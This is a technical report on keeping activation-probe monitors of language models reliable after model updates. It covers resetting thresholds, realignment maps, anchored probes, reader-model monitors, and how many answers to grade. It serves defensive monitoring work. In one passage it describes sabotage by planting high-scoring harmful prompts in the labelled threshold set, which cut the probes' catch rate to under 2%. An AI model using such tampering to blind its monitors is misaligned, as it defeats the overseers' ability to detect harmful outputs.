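Duan had defined success as a gain of 0.05 in at least two of the four tests, and the predictor achieved that gain in three. When only 30% of the probes could be retested, choosing those with the highest predicted risk found up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the alternatives did.

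The gain was smallest for an unfamiliar language model, and most operators are in that situation because Duan studied only two models. The predictor forecasts losses of AUROC, and in Shire and Kim's tests those losses had only a weak and uncertain link to changes in the false-positive rate. Rerunning stored prompts takes so little compute that an operator with a handful of probes can check them all. A forecast is more useful when every check requires people to grade answers, but nobody has tested this kind of predictor on reliability probes.

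### Resetting the threshold

Once the stored prompts have new scores, the operator can set the threshold so that it again flags 1% of them. In all nine of Shire and Kim's first-phase tests, this brought the average false-positive rate on other harmless prompts to within 2% of its target.

Recall then depends on how well the old weights separate the new activations. For Mistral-7B on one dataset, recall was 40% before the update and 79% after it with the old threshold. Resetting the threshold removed the extra false alarms but also lowered recall to 35%, slightly below its original level.

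The stored examples have to be labelled correctly. A threshold that flags 1% of 1,000 prompts can flag ten of them, so if ten harmful prompts with very high scores get into the set, the threshold rises above the scores of all the harmless ones. When Shire and Kim studied this as sabotage, the probes caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. Grading mistakes could do similar damage to a reliability monitor, because wrong answers marked as right also tend to have high scores.

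Operators without a labelled set might instead choose the threshold that flags the same share of live traffic as before. This worked when harmful prompts made up 1% of traffic before and after the update. When their share rose to 5%, recall fell to 21–23% on the main dataset.

The same problem would affect a reliability monitor whenever an update changes the model's error rate. In the earlier example of two normal distributions, 10% of answers are wrong and the monitor flags 10.9% of all answers. If an update doubled the error rate to 20% without changing either distribution, holding the flag rate at 10.9% would mean raising the threshold from 1.645 to 2.08. Recall would then fall from 64% to 47%.

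### Mapping new activations to old ones

A new threshold can't repair a probe whose scores no longer rank outputs correctly by reliability. Realignment, which converts the new model's activations into the form the old probe was trained on, can often repair such a probe without labels.

Suppose an update multiplies every activation h by an invertible matrix R, so that the new activation is h′ = Rh. Multiplying h′ by R⁻¹ recovers h, and the old probe then returns its old score. The operator doesn't know R, but can estimate its inverse by running the same texts through both models and recording each pair of activations. Ridge regression, one way to fit the map, chooses the matrix A that minimises

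Σᵢ ‖A h′ᵢ − hᵢ‖² + λ‖A‖²

The second term keeps the entries of A small, which is necessary because a model with 4,096-dimensional activations gives A about 16.8 million entries, far more than a few thousand texts can determine. The repaired score is

w · A h′ + b = (Aᵀw) · h′ + b

so the operator can compute Aᵀw once and use it as the new probe weights. (Appending a constant 1 to every h′ lets the map correct a shift as well.)

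For example, a probe with weights (1, 0) gives an old activation of (2, 0) a score of 2. If the update rotates activations by 60 degrees, the new activation is (1, 1.73) and the frozen probe gives it a score of 1. The map rotates the activation back, which restores the score to 2 and is equivalent to changing the probe's weights to (0.5, 0.87).

Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of probe, layer and update, of which 111 needed repair. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70. All 111 met this standard, generally by a wide margin. Privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, and realignment brought their averages back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

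Duan fitted the maps on prompts not used to test them and ran two controls. One replaced the fitted map with a random rotation, and the other shuffled the pairs so that each new activation was matched with the old activation of a different prompt. Both controls made the probes much worse, so the improvement depends on matching activations from the same text.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports a similar result for language models under continued training. Probes fell to near chance within 1,500 training steps, and a map fitted on paired activations restored them in all nine cases. Rotation alone corrected only about half of the drift. Full recovery also required stretching or skewing the activations along about 16 to 64 directions, which measuring the angle between old and new probe directions would not detect.

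Realignment was less successful in a concurrent study cited by Shire and Kim. It closed much of the gap between frozen and refitted probes across the stages of post-training, but the realigned probe sometimes ranked prompts worse than the frozen one did.

Realignment also does not reliably restore the old threshold's false-positive rate. Shire and Kim tried it in 27 tests, nine of them on their own fine-tunes, and checked whether the rate came within a factor of 1.5 of its target. It never did with ridge regression, and it missed in 13 of the 27 tests with a Procrustes map, which allows only rotations and reflections. Ridge regression may fail because it shrinks the activations it reconstructs and so narrows the spread of scores, but their tests of this explanation gave mixed results. An operator should therefore realign first and then reset the threshold.

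The old model's activations are essential, and an operator who has deleted the old weights can't produce them. Storing them in advance takes little space. At 16 bits per number, the activations of 1,000 texts at one layer and one token position are about 8 megabytes for a model of this size.

The pharmacists' team could run its old answers through both models to get matching texts. However, a probe for errors may respond to how well the model knows a fact. If fine-tuning teaches the model what sotorasib targets, its activations for that question should change because it now knows the answer, and a flexible map might partly undo that change. Duan's labels did not depend on what the model knew, so the 111 successful repairs don't address this risk.

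### Probes that need less repair

Some probes seem to last longer than others. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tracked probes that predict whether a model will solve a task. One probe, a small separate network trained on a model's hidden states at step 200,000 of the model's training, still had an AUROC of about 0.75 at the final checkpoint. A similar probe for Apertus-8B, trained at step 400,000, had an AUROC of 0.743 at step 2,627,000. These results are direct evidence about predicting a model's own mistakes, but they cover only pretraining, and post-training may change activations differently.

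In the same experiments, a probe built from a LoRA adapter went out of date because the adapter modifies particular weights, and those weights had changed. This suggests a trade-off for Obeso and colleagues' detectors. Adding LoRA adapters to the probe raised its AUROC from 0.87 to 0.90 on long answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but the version with adapters might need retraining sooner.

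The position at which the probe reads also matters. *Represented but misread* (2026) transferred probes for a text's authorship between base and post-trained models. When the probes read the text's own tokens, class separation fell by an average of at most 0.15 standard deviations at any depth. A loss of that size would lower an AUROC of 0.92 to about 0.90. The probes transferred less well at the position where the model forms its answer. A reliability probe that reads a finished answer as text may therefore survive post-training better than one that reads the last token before the answer, though authorship is a very different property from correctness.

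Anchored probes address the problem by changing what the probe reads. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos described each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of examples, called anchors:

r(x) = [angle(h(x), h(a₁)), …, angle(h(x), h(a_k))]

The experiments on trivia and mathematics used 300 anchors, so the probe received 300 numbers regardless of the model's size. The main version of the method joins the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring the angles, which avoids having to match layers between models. After an update, the operator runs the anchor texts through the new model once, without needing labels or the old model's activations.

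The angles between activations and anchors don't change when an update rotates or uniformly rescales all the activations, because the anchors move too. They do change when an update adds the same vector to every activation. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 90 degrees apart, but adding (1, 1) to both reduces the angle to 37 degrees. Anchoring should therefore cancel the rotational half of the drift that Dingeto measured, but it isn't guaranteed to cancel the rest.

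Anchoring reduced accuracy only slightly on the original model, and it raised AUROC from 0.779 to 0.818 for predicting correct mathematical solutions. Bakker and Louizos compared how far AUROC exceeded 0.5 before and after moving a probe to another model. When they used validation data to choose the source model, transferred probes kept 91% of this margin for predicting correct answers to trivia questions, 88% for mathematics and 85% for unsafe responses.

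Anchored safety probes that used all the layers kept more of their AUROC than standard probes did after quantization and after LoRA or QLoRA fine-tuning on refusals. Replacing the standard prompt with a minimal one changed the AUROC of transferred probes on trivia by about 0.01, less than it did for probes trained and tested on the same model.

Transfer could still fail badly. On TruthfulQA, every probe transferred to Llama-3.2-3B performed near chance, although a probe trained on that model worked well. Llama-3.2-3B was also the least accurate of the six models on these questions. On another benchmark, a probe from a 1-billion-parameter Llama reached 0.948 on the 70-billion-parameter version, but a probe from the larger model performed near chance on the smaller one. Models that often answer incorrectly seem to be poor targets for transfer, even though monitoring is most important for them.

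Transfer losses were larger when measured by recall at a 10% false-positive rate than by AUROC, especially on TruthfulQA and for unsafe responses. Fixing the false-positive rate implies a new threshold for each model, so the experiments don't show whether an anchored probe can keep its old threshold.

### A separate model that reads the answers

A monitor can avoid using the answering model's activations by having a second model read the finished text. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) describes such a monitor for assistants that answer from retrieved documents. The second model processes the documents, the question and the answer in one pass, without generating text. A linear probe on that model's middle-layer activations, averaged over the answer's tokens, estimates the probability that the answer contains unsupported claims.

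They trained the probe on 15,090 labelled answers and tested it on 2,700 others from six models. AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894 across four readers. Asking each reader directly whether the answer contained unsupported claims gave an AUROC at least 0.166 lower, so the activations contained information missing from the reader's verdict.

The six models also appeared in the training data, so Rathmayr and colleagues retrained the probe with each one left out in turn. This lowered AUROC by no more than about 0.02. If the pharmacists' assistant quotes from hospital documents, the team could fine-tune or replace the assistant without changing the reader model's activations for any given text.

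The reader itself must stay fixed, because running it at a different numerical precision from the one used in training lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16, far more than the typical quantization losses in Duan. The operator controls the reader, though, and can keep its configuration unchanged even when the assistant has to change.

Updates to the assistant can still make the threshold unsuitable by changing how often answers are wrong. Across all six models, 34.9% of answers contained unsupported claims, and flagging every answer with an estimated probability above 0.5 worked nearly as well as the best possible threshold. The largest reader's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.763 overall but only about 0.40 on the two models with an error rate of about 10%. An update that made the assistant much more accurate could similarly leave reviewers with mostly false alarms.

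The retrieval task's documents give the reader the evidence it needs, but without them it must rely on what it learned in training. Obeso and colleagues tested probes with LoRA adapters on answers from other models, and AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the probe's own model. All the probes did better on answers from smaller models than from larger ones. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a larger model may state facts that the reader hasn't learned and can't distinguish from fabrications. If so, a fixed reader will gradually get worse at detecting fabrications as the assistant improves.

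Reading each answer with a second model also takes time. The four readers in the retrieval study took 60 to 198 milliseconds per answer on a data-centre graphics processor, whereas a probe on the assistant's own activations adds almost no time.

### Why stored labels expire

The label in a reliability test describes what a particular model answered, so it can become wrong when the model changes, whereas harmless prompts stay harmless after an update.

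Overall accuracy does not show how many stored labels are now wrong, because new errors offset corrected ones. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) therefore counts the questions that a model got right before post-training and wrong afterwards separately from those it got wrong before and right afterwards. If the pharmacists' assistant goes from 800 right answers in 1,000 to 850, it may have corrected 90 errors and made 40 new ones. That would make 130 stored labels wrong, although accuracy rose by only five percentage points.

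Using these labels to reset the threshold would weaken the monitor. The 800 answers the team believes are right include 40 new errors. If scores follow the same two normal distributions as before, the threshold that flags 5% of these 800 answers is about 1.95. It flags only 2.5% of the answers that are actually right and catches 52% of the wrong ones. With correct labels, the threshold would be 1.645 and would catch 64% of the wrong answers.

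The old questions and reference answers are still valid, and any new answer that matches an old one word for word can take the old one's grade. The labels also still apply to the old answers, so those answers can be used in the first stage of the two-stage test described earlier, which checks only the scoring.

Grading the new answers introduces errors. Obeso and colleagues had Claude search the web to check names, dates and other details in long answers. In a test with planted errors, Claude found 80.6% of them and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged details as unsupported. For short answers, Srey and colleagues compared probes trained on labels from three automatic graders. Probes trained on a language model's judgments consistently had a higher AUROC than those trained on labels from word overlap or a dedicated text-alignment model.

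Refitting a probe takes few graded answers. In the same study, most of the benefit came from the first 128 to 256, and adding more brought modest gains for the best features. Checking the refitted probe usually takes more graded answers than refitting it.

### How many answers to grade

The false-positive rate depends only on right answers. To estimate a rate p to within a margin e at 95% confidence, the number of right answers needed is approximately

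n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / e²

For a rate of about 5% and a margin of one percentage point, the team needs 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0001, or about 1,825 right answers. If 90% of the model's answers are right, the team must grade about 2,030 answers to find that many. Its existing thousand questions would provide about 900 right answers and a margin of 1.4 points.

Measuring recall, the share of wrong answers the monitor catches, can take more work because wrong answers are scarcer. If recall is near 50%, estimating it to within five points requires about 385 wrong answers. At an error rate of 10%, finding that many means grading about 3,850 answers, and the number rises as the assistant becomes more accurate.

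Detecting a large change in the false-positive rate takes far fewer graded answers than measuring the new rate precisely. Suppose the team grades enough answers to find 400 right ones, which is too few for a precise estimate, and raises an alarm if the monitor flags 29 or more of them. If the rate is still 5%, the monitor should flag about 20, and would set off the alarm only about 3% of the time. If the rate has doubled to 10%, it should flag about 40, and would set off the alarm about 97% of the time.

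All these figures assume that the answers are independent and respond to questions users actually ask. Twenty rewordings of one question about sotorasib provide less evidence than twenty separate questions, because the model is likely to get most of the rewordings right or most of them wrong. The answers used to check a threshold must also be different from those used to choose it. If the team sets a threshold to flag 5% of 900 right answers, the threshold will flag 5% of those answers by construction, whatever share of right answers it flags in the next day's traffic.
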